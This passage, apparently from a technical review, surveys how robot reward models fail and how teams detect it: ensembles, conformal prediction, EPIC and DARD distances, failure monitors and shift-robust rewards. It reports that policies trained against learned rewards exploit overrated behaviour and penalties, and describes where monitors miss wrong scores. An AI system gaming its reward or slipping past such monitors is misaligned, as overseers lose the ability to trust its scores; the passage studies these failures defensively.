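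combined score = −β × log(average of exp(−scoreᵢ / β))

A very large β gives the average of the models' scores, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If all the models give a score of 5, the result is 5 for every β. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance with five models, and still 37% with 16.

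Nobody appears to have measured how often an ensemble of robot reward models agrees on a wrong score because of a shared spurious feature. The nearest evidence comes from models developed by different teams. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Robometer and RoboReward 8B both gave the wrong drawer high scores, so comparing the two would have given an engineer little warning. Tian and colleagues tested three models built in quite different ways, and all three gave rising scores as the lid hit the bowl. Copies of one model trained on the same recordings would presumably share even more errors.

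Disagreement can still be informative. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement within an ensemble predicting a robot's motion correlated with the ensemble's prediction error at 0.58 or higher, even among predictions the same number of steps ahead. However, engineers can check a dynamics model like this one against what the robot does next, which they cannot do with a reward. For language models, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data disagreed about the same responses.

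Shortcuts in the training data don't always make an ensemble's models agree. In experiments on image classifiers, *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) found that ensembles disagreed on virtually all test images in one dataset with a perfect shortcut. With a weaker shortcut, their uncertainty was as diffuse as with none. Engineers could try to make the models' errors less alike by starting from different pretrained networks. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, this has helped with language models, though some shared errors remained.

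### When no available reward fits

Bayesian methods and ensembles compare only the rewards they can represent, and a person may want something that none of those rewards expresses. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for a robot to detect this. In its model, the probability that a person chooses a trajectory is proportional to exp(−β × cost). Most methods fix β, which describes how consistently people choose low-cost trajectories. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer β together with the cost weights, and they interpret β as the robot's confidence that it can explain the person's behaviour.

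Suppose the person can choose among three trajectories. Under a hypothesis that fits, the chosen trajectory has a cost of 1 and the other two have a cost of 3 each, while under a hypothesis that does not fit, these values are reversed.

| β | Probability of the choice if the hypothesis fits | Probability of the choice if it does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

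When the hypothesis fits, a high β makes the person's choice most probable. When it does not, β = 0 does best, which amounts to treating the person as acting at random. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the robot has evidence that its family of rewards lacks something. (Doubling all the weights and halving β would give the same predictions, so Bobu and colleagues keep the overall size of the weights fixed.)

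In one study, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three concerns: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people demonstrated keeping away from the laptop, the robot could infer the right weights with high confidence from one good demonstration. Its confidence was slightly lower when it used all 12 demonstrations, because some were clumsy. In another example, a computer generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person's body, a concern the robot could not represent. The robot then spread its belief almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

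A robot also has to interpret corrections while it is moving, when there is no time for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut that compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ × (actual push² − gentlest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the model's weight on a person's effort. Suppose the person pushes with a force of 5 when 4 would have been enough. The difference of squares is 25 − 16 = 9. If 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, and β is less than half as large. In the second case, much of the effort went into something the robot does not represent, such as turning the cup upright.

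The robot changes its weights less when it estimates that its model explains a push poorly. In one test, a person pushed the arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's model included only distance from the table. The usual method, with a fixed β, learned a false preference about that distance, and the arm swung back and forth. With an inferred β, the arm moved smoothly and the robot learned almost nothing from the corrections. It still did not learn to keep the cup upright, but it could have stopped to ask what the person wanted.

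The warning is harder to rely on when the reward model is more flexible. Bobu and colleagues note that a large family of rewards may explain a person's input fairly well even when it lacks the right reward. The robot then treats the person as slightly clumsy, when the person is actually responding to something the rewards leave out. It would take many varied corrections to show that no single reward explains them all. Bobu and colleagues used only a few features in their experiments, whereas a large neural network could fit almost any single correction.

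### Conformal prediction, step by step

None of these uncertainty estimates comes with a promise about how often the model will be wrong. *Conformal prediction* provides one by comparing a model's past errors with its errors on new cases. For a reward model, it could work as follows:

1. Collect 19 robot attempts that the model did not train on, and have people score them.
2. For each attempt, subtract the people's score from the model's score. The result is how far the model overrated the attempt.
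3. Sort the 19 results from smallest to largest. With an error budget of 10%, the threshold is in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so it is the 18th smallest. If the position is not a whole number, round it up.
4. For a new attempt, subtract the threshold from the model's score. With at least 90% probability, the people's score will be no lower than the result.

If the 18th smallest result is 0.3 and the model scores a new attempt at 0.8, we expect people to score it at 0.5 or higher. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the threshold will be large.

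The 20 attempts must be *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new result is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls among the first 18 is 18/20, or 90%.

Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. If 80% of a robot's attempts are pick-ups and 20% are pours, the limit could hold for 90% of all attempts but only half of the pours.

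Optimisation-induced shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose a team calibrates the model on the robot's starting policy and then trains the robot against the model's scores. Training favours behaviour that the model overrates, so new attempts land in the 19th and 20th places more often than one time in ten. If the model overrates half of the trained policy's attempts by more than 0.3, the limit holds only half the time. The team's calculation still gives a threshold of 0.3, so it doesn't reveal this failure either.

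Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the same ranking argument for language models. Their theorem assumes that a new response is exchangeable with the calibration data, which come from the same distribution as the reward model's training data. But they note that a policy produces responses outside that distribution during training. The intervals may still be useful there, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they contain the true reward as often as intended.

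### A robot that asks before it acts

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) uses conformal prediction on a real robot arm that puts a cup in one of two bins or inserts a block into one of two holes. The arm's policy proposes ten action sequences, and a separate network predicts what the cameras would show after each. Google's Gemini describes the predicted outcomes in words, then estimates the probability that each is what the user asked for. It can also choose "none of the above". Like a reward model, Gemini judges possible behaviour against an instruction, but it chooses among descriptions instead of giving scores.

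The team calibrated the threshold on 80 combinations of a scene and an instruction, marking the correct options at every stage of the task. Each combination's error score was one minus the lowest probability that Gemini gave to any correct option. With an error budget of 15%, 81 × 0.85 = 68.85, which rounds up to 69, so the threshold is the 69th smallest score. If the threshold were 0.8, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

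If only one action sequence remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the user a question, such as which bin to use. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and learns from the correction.

The table gives results for the cup task, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. A wrong action is one that failed when the robot could have asked for help. Forewarn is an earlier method that uses a similar model without calibration.

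| Method | Success, clear | Success, ambiguous | Wrong action, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | does not ask |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 10% |
| The same after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Calibration with questions reduced wrong actions on ambiguous instructions from eight in 20 to two in 20. The team also tested a method that asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. With that method, a person had to control the robot for 16% of the steps on the cup task and 26% on the block task, compared with 6% and 5% for the calibrated system. The copies can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every grasp would work, so disagreement also leads to requests for help that aren't needed.

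The test instructions came from the same lists as the calibration instructions, and the scenes came from the same distribution. The experiment therefore tested the guarantee only under conditions where it should hold, not in a new kitchen or with new objects. After the policy learned from corrections, its actions changed, so Yuan and colleagues recalibrated the system. They also assume that the predicted images and Gemini's descriptions are correct. If the network predicts that a cup will land in the bin but the real cup bounces out, the calculation does not account for the error.

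### Uncertainty estimates or examples of failure

Collecting failures on real robots is slow and sometimes dangerous, and no collection will cover everything that can go wrong in people's homes. Tian and colleagues describe the opposing view that teams should improve reward models' uncertainty estimates instead of collecting failures. They reply that a false positive rate is extremely hard to calibrate from successes alone.

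Conformal prediction can use successful attempts alone to set a threshold that most new successes will pass, but this doesn't limit how many failures pass. Suppose a team has 19 successful attempts and accepts any new attempt that scores at least as high as the second lowest of them. A new success from the same distribution will pass at least 90% of the time, but failures that score as highly as successes will pass just as often. In Luo and colleagues' drawer recordings, wrong-object failures passed Robometer's threshold even more often than successes did.

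Recalibration has the same problem. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call a robot policy calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in 80% of the trials for which it reports 80% confidence. One method they discuss uses trials with known outcomes to fit a curve from reported confidence to success rate. If all those trials were successes, the best-fitting curve would approach 100% confidence everywhere.

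A team can directly estimate how often a reward model accepts failures by testing it on labelled ones. If the model rejects all 60 failures in a test, the team can be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 5% of similar failures. The restriction to similar failures is important because tests on dropped mugs reveal little about how the model will score a robot that puts a hot pan on a plastic tray. Defenders of uncertainty estimates rightly point out that uncertainty can at least flag a scene as unfamiliar before anyone has recorded a failure there, although an unfamiliar scene isn't necessarily a bad one.

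Training on failures has not solved the problem either. Liang and colleagues report that VLAC-Cut, a reward model trained on failures and recoveries, was the best of the specialised single-camera models at detecting drops in task progress, but it still missed most cases in which a robot lost something it had already achieved. Failure data may be easier to obtain than critics assume, however, since companies and laboratories already record many failures in normal use. Tian and colleagues mainly ask them to keep these recordings.

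A team could also combine the two approaches by looking for failures on which current models are highly uncertain, which Tian and colleagues suggest may be especially worth collecting. The evidence for choosing data this way is weak. Christiano and colleagues found that it made results worse on some tasks, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an experiment on language models in which it did no better than choosing at random. This method would also miss failures like the wrong drawer if the models agreed on a high score.

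## Checks made from outside the reward model

If several reward models all give the wrong drawer a high score, their uncertainty gives no warning. Engineers can instead use checks that do not depend on the reward model's confidence. One is a *novelty detector*, a separate system that learns what the training data look like and raises an alarm when the robot's situation differs from them. But an unfamiliar situation can have a right score and a familiar one a wrong score, so there are four cases:

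| | Right score | Wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar situation | No alarm, and none needed | No alarm, so the error goes unnoticed |
| Unfamiliar situation | False alarm | Useful alarm |

A check that flags inputs unlike the training data would raise a false alarm over a new tablecloth under the laptop, and might raise a useful one over a tablet in the path of the coffee. It raises no alarm over the wrong drawer, because the data include drawers of that kind.

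Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts, 100 of them in unfamiliar situations, and the reward model wrongly scores 30 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Even a perfect novelty detector would catch only 30 of the 75 wrong scores, and 70 of its 100 alarms would be false. *RoboVAD* (Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu, 2026) adds that the same movement may be right or wrong depending on the task. For example, letting go of an object is correct over the container but a failure on the way there.

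### A distance between two rewards

Engineers who already have a trusted reward can compare the learned one with it. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because potential shaping changes a reward's values without changing the best behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between two rewards without training a policy on either.

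The first step removes shaping from each reward:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γm

M(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, over randomly chosen actions and next states, and m is the average of M over all states. In the earlier shaping example, Φ is 5 at the doorway and γ is 0.9, so the doorway bonus, considered alone, gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for moving there from the counter. If the counter, doorway and desk are equally likely, M is −3.5 at the doorway and 1.5 at the counter, and m is −1/6. The formula then gives 4.5 − 3.15 − 1.5 + 0.15 = 0, so the bonus disappears.

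The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation ignores differences of scale, which do not affect the best policy either. The last step turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlations of 1, 0 and −1 give distances of 0, 0.71 and 1. The distance rises steeply as the correlation drops below 1, reaching 0.1 at a correlation of 0.98.

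EPIC can detect a difference between rewards that training a policy in the original environment would miss. In one small grid, two rewards lead to the same route past a cliff if the robot never slips, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. On a slippery floor, one of them makes a detour away from the edge worthwhile.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much true reward the robot loses by optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics, if the chosen transitions cover what the robot will do. The limit is loose, though, and for rewards that are always +1 or −1, it is below the worst possible loss only when the distance is less than 1/(8K), where K is at least 1 and grows as coverage gets poorer.

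*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects that this guarantee covers only optimal policies, and shows that EPIC does not bound the worst-case loss as the paper defines it. The STARC distances do bound that loss. They also ignore next-state redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but leaves the expected reward for each action the same. Ignoring it is correct only while the dynamics stay fixed, so a distance of zero in the old kitchen would guarantee little in a new one.

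### How well the distance predicts performance

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data and measured each one's distance from the true reward over transitions from random actions, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

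| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from exact labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
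| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, policies were good when the EPIC distance was small and bad when it was large, even after the wall had moved. But the rewards fall into two groups that are far apart, so the test does not show whether EPIC can choose between two fairly good rewards. The policies trained alongside the two adversarial rewards did well in the original maze, so those rewards failed only when a new policy had to learn from them, as in the retraining tests.

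The researchers designed the last reward to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The expert almost never goes there, so the distance was practically zero over the expert's transitions, even though the reward produced one of the worst policies in the table. Only the distance computed over the mixture revealed the problem. A robotics team that has only good demonstrations could miss the same kind of error.

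Another problem with using EPIC on rewards learned from data is that its averages include moves between any two states, even moves the robot could never make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No recording contains such a move, so its learned reward is arbitrary and distorts the EPIC distance.

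Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the dynamics to choose the next states, so it averages only over transitions that are possible or nearly so. They compared the two distances on a task of avoiding bouncing balls and on Reacher, the simulated two-jointed arm. The table gives the results for transitions from random actions, and here higher returns are better.

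| Task | Reward learned from | EPIC | DARD | Return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | Exact labels | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing balls | Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | Exact labels | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

On the balls task, EPIC placed both rewards about as far from the true reward as an unrelated one would be, yet both produced policies at least as good as the true reward's. On Reacher, EPIC ranked the two in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly on both tasks, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 were too close to suggest that one policy would earn less than half as much as the other.

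DARD is only valid while the dynamics stay much the same. EPIC includes impossible moves because new dynamics may make them possible, and in that case its large distances might be a justified warning. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unsuitable where neighbouring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, since small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison. They say this is typical of robots with short time steps and a smooth reward, such as one for distance to the goal.

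Both distances also need many transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) that a grid of 100 cells has at least 10,000 possible moves between cells, but a robot that can only step to a neighbouring cell will make fewer than 400 of them. The averages then rest on a small and unrepresentative sample. The distance they propose adds more averaging terms to compensate.

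The most serious practical obstacle is the need for a reference reward, because a team that had the true reward would not need to learn one. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large human dataset. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and the learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one, but someone still has to establish the 0.05 bound. They also suggest grouping reward models by distance and trusting the larger groups. This would fail if most of the models had learned the same wrong rule.

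### Monitors that learn from successes

As the robot works, a monitor can compare current observations with recordings of successful attempts, without using a reward. Most such monitors are designed to detect policy failures, so they provide only indirect evidence about the reward.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a monitor that reduces each moment of an attempt to one number and raises an alarm if that number crosses a threshold. In the version that worked most consistently, a network learns to turn observations from successful attempts into noise with a bell-curve distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up far from the centre, and the monitor uses that distance as its number. The conformal threshold is calibrated on other successful attempts and varies over the course of the task.

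The tests covered several versions of the failure detector on four simulated tasks and on a pair of real robot arms that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. Some tests also changed the conditions, for example by raising the simulated camera 10 cm partway through or by crumpling the towel and laying a spatula beside it. The best version in each test averaged about 75% accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real arms. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. A team using the detector would probably do somewhat worse, since it has to pick a version before knowing which is best.

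Even 75% accuracy leads to many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts, and the monitor catches three quarters of the failures and flags a quarter of the successes. It will raise about 30 alarms, and 22 or 23 of them will be false.

A threshold calibrated in familiar conditions can also stop working in new ones. It still worked when the simulated camera moved. On the real arms, some versions of the monitor flagged every attempt under the new conditions, although the robot succeeded in 58% of those attempts with the towel and 40% with the spill. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but a team would first have to collect them. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. They also found that the monitor sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper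 was open, than on the images. Such a monitor would be unlikely to detect that the robot had picked up the wrong object.

### Separating harmless change from failure

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, try to remove the false alarms directly. Their monitor, FIDeL, works in three stages:

1. It divides each camera image into patches and calculates how much the patches would have to change to match the demonstrations at their most similar moment.
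2. It compares each patch with its own conformal threshold, and flags the image if too many patches exceed theirs.
3. It passes flagged images to a vision-language model, along with the matching demonstration image, a description of the task and a map of the suspicious areas. The model decides whether the change is harmless or a failure.

The team recorded ten household and industrial tasks that include both kinds of change, such as someone walking past in the background or the robot spilling a cup. They also tested FIDeL on a soldering task performed by a trained policy. On that task, the share of normal images that the first two stages left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points when images with harmless changes counted as normal. With the third stage, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of failure images and left 74.8% of the others unflagged. Because these rates are per image, a robot that stopped at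 every flagged image might stop several times in one attempt.

The third stage receives only what the first two flagged, so it cannot catch a failure that looks like the demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues mention pressing buttons in the wrong order, where each image may look normal on its own. The third stage is also the same kind of network as many reward models, and may make the same mistakes about what counts as success.

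Dura and colleagues retested FIDeL on their own benchmark of 1,078 recordings of a low-cost arm. They trained on tasks with cubes, in which the failures were dropped objects and failed grasps, then tested on new tasks (pouring rice and putting rings on a peg) and new failures (collisions and misplaced objects). The table gives the probability that a monitor scores a random failure image as more unusual than a random normal one, so guessing would again give 50%. The last two rows are their own motion-analysis networks.

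| Monitor | Familiar tasks and failures | New failures | New tasks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDeL | 56.3% | 52.1% | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| Trained on normal motion only | 73.6% | 79.6% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| Trained on normal motion and failures | 94.6% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 66.7% |

FIDeL did little better than guessing, and none of the nine monitors tested reached 70% when both the task and the failure were new. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDeL because the benchmark labels small physical slips from which the robot may recover, as well as failures that ruin the task. The last two rows bear on the dispute over failure data. Training on failures helped greatly with failures of the same kinds, but the network trained without failures did better on new kinds.

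### What an alarm means for the learned reward

If a monitor and a reward model both learned from the same fifty demonstrations, an alarm means that those demonstrations contain little like the present scene, and that the reward model is extrapolating. Its score may still be right, but the data give little reason to trust it, so a team could keep the attempt out of training until a person has scored it. Attempts with both an alarm and a high score are the most urgent to check, because the robot may have failed despite the high score.

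An alarm is weaker evidence of a wrong reward when the reward model is general-purpose and trained on a million recordings, because a scene unlike the monitor's local data may still resemble the reward model's training data. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the reward is right, because the monitor may be insensitive to the detail that the reward model gets wrong. None of these monitoring studies measured how often an alarm coincided with a wrong reward.

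Subtracting the monitor's output from the reward during training would be risky, because the policies in Tien and colleagues' experiments learned to exploit a similar penalty.

### Asking a person about each new situation

A person can decide whether an unfamiliar situation is harmless. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that pauses when its camera image looks risky or unfamiliar and waits for a supervisor to label the image safe or risky. The label then becomes training data. The supervisor can also stop the robot if they notice a fault that the system missed.

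The system compresses each image to 12 numbers, adds the time elapsed in the task, and passes them to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions follow nearby examples and whose uncertainty grows with distance from them. The risk score is the predicted risk plus the uncertainty, clipped to between 0 and 1, and the robot pauses when the score is above 0.5. If an image had a predicted risk of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.6, the robot would pause only because the image is unfamiliar.

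Vanc and colleagues tried this with an arm that picked up a peg, opened a small door and put the peg back. They trained on 4 to 10 runs per skill. On the kinds of fault included in the training data, the Gaussian process was right 92% to 99% of the time, and an ordinary neural network did nearly as well. On new faults, such as a hand or loose cables in view, the Gaussian process caught 85 of 100, while the ordinary network, which had no measure of unfamiliarity, caught 38.

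Compressing each image to 12 numbers often discarded the angle of the peg, which determines whether the gripper can pick it up. With more than 16 numbers, the system was uncertain about nearly all images, including familiar ones.

Vanc and colleagues did not measure how much of the supervisor's time this takes, but their results allow a rough estimate. In 35 test runs of the peg task, the system judged 92% of 8,600 images correctly and missed almost no faults, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. These averaged about 20 images per run, or one second of video. If the images were consecutive, the supervisor would have to answer one needless question in each run of about 12 seconds. New labels should make such questions rarer over time, although any change of room or lighting could bring them back. The experiments took place in a laboratory with steady lighting and fixed arm movements.

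### Which check to use, and when

The checks differ in what they need and in when a team can run them. The table also includes three from earlier sections.

| Check | True or trusted reward | New rollouts | Human labels | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Needed | None if recorded transitions suffice | Only to build the trusted reward | Before training |
| DARD | Needed, with a model of the dynamics | As for EPIC | As for EPIC | Before training |
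| Training a new policy on the frozen reward | Needed, unless people judge the result | Many | If there is no true reward | Before use, usually in simulation |
| Saliency maps and altered scenes | Not needed | None | An engineer's judgement | Before training |
| CriticHack's test of average scores | Not needed | 120 to 512 from the starting policy | One per rollout | Before training |
| FAIL-Detect | Not needed | Successes for calibration | Which rollouts succeeded | During training and in use |
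| FIDeL | Not needed | None beyond the demonstrations | A description of the task | During training and in use |
| ILeSiA | Not needed | A few per skill | One at each pause | In use |

The monitors are the only checks in the table designed to run while the robot works, but they are weakest at catching wrong scores in familiar scenes. Finding those errors usually takes a second judgement of the same behaviour, from a trusted reward or a person. A team that can label only a few rollouts during training could choose those with the highest scores, whether or not a monitor has flagged them, because optimisation pushes overrated behaviour to the top. If a fifth of those rollouts were failures, labelling 20 of them at random would reveal at least one failure about 99% of the time. If only a twentieth were failures, it would find none more than a third of the time.

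## Tests of rewards built to hold under shift

Monitors and labels can reveal that a reward has gone wrong. Several groups have tried to prevent such failures by building rewards meant to survive a change of scene, wording or objects. Each of these methods relies on something else staying the same. Demo2Reward's rewritten instructions, for example, depend on the camera view. A test that changes only what a method was designed to ignore is therefore fairly easy. Tests that change what the method relies on are more informative, but researchers run them less often.

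### Rewards from videos of people

A robot's recordings usually show one table in one laboratory, while videos of people show the same tasks in many rooms. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) used a small amount of robot data and a broad collection of such human videos to train a network to predict whether two videos show the same task. An engineer then supplies a video of a person doing the task, and the reward is the network's score for how well the robot's behaviour matches it.

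Chen, Nair and Finn report that the reward worked in unseen environments and on unseen tasks without further training. They also used it with a planner that predicts what the camera would show after each possible action. Guided by one video of a person, a real WidowX200 arm solved tasks in an environment that was not in its training data.

The method assumes that a robot doing a task looks enough like a person doing it. Its videos also show people succeeding, so they contain little about what makes an attempt fail. A robot arm that reaches for a mug, lifts it and then drops it would match much of a video of a person doing the task.

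### Asking a pretrained model whether the robot succeeded

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model from 2022, on people's judgments of success and failure. Their approach, SuccessVQA, treats success detection as question answering. The model receives eight frames from a clip of about seven seconds and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and answers yes or no. They compared it with networks designed for each setting.

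A test in a simulated house measured how well Flamingo and the custom network handled new wording after training on 546,887 attempts. When new agents attempted familiar tasks, Flamingo's accuracy was 85.0% and the custom network's was 85.4%, with successes and failures weighted equally so that guessing gives 50%. On new tasks, such as hitting a candle with a pillow when the word "hit" had never appeared in training, accuracy fell to 59.3% and 49.9%. People reach about 88% because they sometimes disagree, so on new tasks pretraining closed only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and human judgement.

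Du and colleagues tested changes in appearance with a real robot arm that inserts gears into a basket or removes them. They trained on the front camera, then tested on the back camera and on scenes with added pegs and a board. The table averages their results over three sizes of gear.

| Task and model | Familiar scenes | Other camera | Added objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert, custom networks | 98.5% | 60.7% | 81.9% |
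| Insert, Flamingo | 95.1% | 90.2% | 94.1% |
| Remove, custom networks | 98.1% | 70.8% | 93.3% |
| Remove, Flamingo | 84.2% | 77.3% | 83.6% |

Flamingo lost much less accuracy than the custom networks in the changed scenes, but the custom networks still judged removals more accurately when there were extra objects. The figures for familiar scenes include the training attempts, so part of each drop may be ordinary overfitting.

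An attempt counted as successful if the first clip showed the task undone and the last showed it done. This rule works for inserting gears, but it would miss problems that occur in between, such as coffee spilled on the way to the desk. Du and colleagues also used these success judgments to select demonstrations for a policy to imitate. In one comparison, policies trained on demonstrations selected by Flamingo and by the custom network inserted the large gear in 30% and 33% of 100 attempts, respectively. The researchers did not train a policy using the detector as a reward under the new camera, and they call for more work on reward hacking before anyone uses it that way.

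### Translating a new scene into a familiar one

In the coffee example, the robot learned to avoid laptops when its owner wanted to protect everything that water can damage. Amin, Dennler and Bobu leave such a reward unchanged and translate the new scene into one it can score. Their method, GIFT, has four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, receives the person's demonstrations along with ordinary trajectories in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. Both consist of labelled numbers, for instance the mug's distance from the laptop at each moment. The model infers an intention that explains the difference, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics.
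2. It turns the intention into a question about objects, such as whether an object is electronic.
3. For each object in the new scene, it names the training object that plays the same part, or labels the new object a distractor.
4. The old reward scores a trajectory with the training objects' names in place of the new ones and all positions unchanged.

Suppose the old reward subtracts 3 when the mug passes over a laptop, and the new desk has a tablet and an empty bowl. GIFT treats the tablet as a laptop and the bowl as a distractor. The reward then subtracts 3 for a route over the tablet and nothing for a route over the bowl.

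Amin and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm on four tabletop tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. The backpack and drawer tasks each had two possible intentions, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. There were more than 50 objects in all, and the test objects differed from the training objects. Three other methods also matched new objects to old ones. One used the objects' appearance, another used the similarity of their descriptions, and the third used the same language model without an inferred intention.

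For 250 pairs of trajectories per scene, the researchers checked whether the old reward, applied after matching, picked the trajectory that the simulated person preferred. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on the mug and spill tasks and by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks. The other methods' mistakes were understandable, since a toothbrush resembles a packed paintbrush in name and a broomstick resembles it in shape, while modelling clay resembles it in neither. Even when the researchers used the test answers to set the best threshold for appearance and description, they reduced one kind of error only by increasing another. The language model without an intention missed many relevant objects.

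They also recreated two tasks on a real Franka arm. They used the reward to compare four trajectories at a time, each moving a different new object. It favoured the trajectory that moved the clay when the task was packing art supplies, and the one that moved a phone when the task was storing valuables. Choosing among four trajectories puts little optimisation pressure on the reward, and they did not train a policy against it.

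### When the inferred intention is wrong

Amin and colleagues list a wrongly inferred intention as a limitation of GIFT but did not measure its effect. A person who packs a paintbrush might intend to pack art supplies or only painting supplies. If the model infers painting supplies, it will likely treat the clay as a distractor, and the robot will lose no reward for leaving it behind. In the coffee example, the model might infer that liquids should stay away from computers. A passport on the desk would then likely be a distractor, and the robot would get the same reward for carrying the mug over the passport as over bare wood. GIFT doesn't estimate its confidence in the intention, so it would give no warning of either failure.

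The researchers used a network that compares sentences to check whether the inferred intentions resembled the true ones. The inferred intentions were closer to the true ones than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects" was. This is a weak test, because sentences about art supplies and painting supplies are also close to each other.

A bound in the paper's appendix limits how much the translation can change a score:

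change in score ≤ L × Σ (1 − similarity)

The sum runs over the steps of the trajectory, and L limits how much the reward can differ between dissimilar states. But the language model rates the similarity using the inferred intention, and in the experiments its ratings were always 0 or 1. If it wrongly treats a bowl as a laptop, the similarity is 1 and the formula allows no change in the score, but the score does change, so the bound's assumption fails. The bound also compares the new score with the one the learned reward would have given the untranslated scene, and that score may itself be wrong.

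GIFT may also mishandle unfamiliar objects, because its language model is instructed to label an object a distractor if it has no strong match. A sleeping cat in the arm's path would probably count as irrelevant, since nothing in the demonstrations resembles it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' cautious planner, by contrast, avoided unfamiliar terrain. GIFT also assumes that the robot has correct names for everything on the table, and none of the tests used wrong names.

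### A short program in place of a network

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) keep appearance out of the reward function itself. Their method, FLORA, shares its name with NVIDIA's labelling tools but is a different system. From five demonstrations, it produces a short program that calculates progress from the positions of tracked points.

A person first marks the relevant objects, such as the gripper, lid and box, in one reference image. In each new attempt, one vision network finds these objects in the first frame, and another tracks points on them in three dimensions. FLORA expresses the points' positions relative to the objects, so a red box on the left and a blue box on the right give similar numbers if their lids move the same way.

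GPT-4.1 then writes candidate programs, and a search adjusts the thresholds and weights in each one. A program does well if it divides the task into the right stages and its output rises over time in the demonstrations. The search uses three demonstrations and holds out two to help choose among programs. GPT-4.1 revises the best candidates, and the process repeats.

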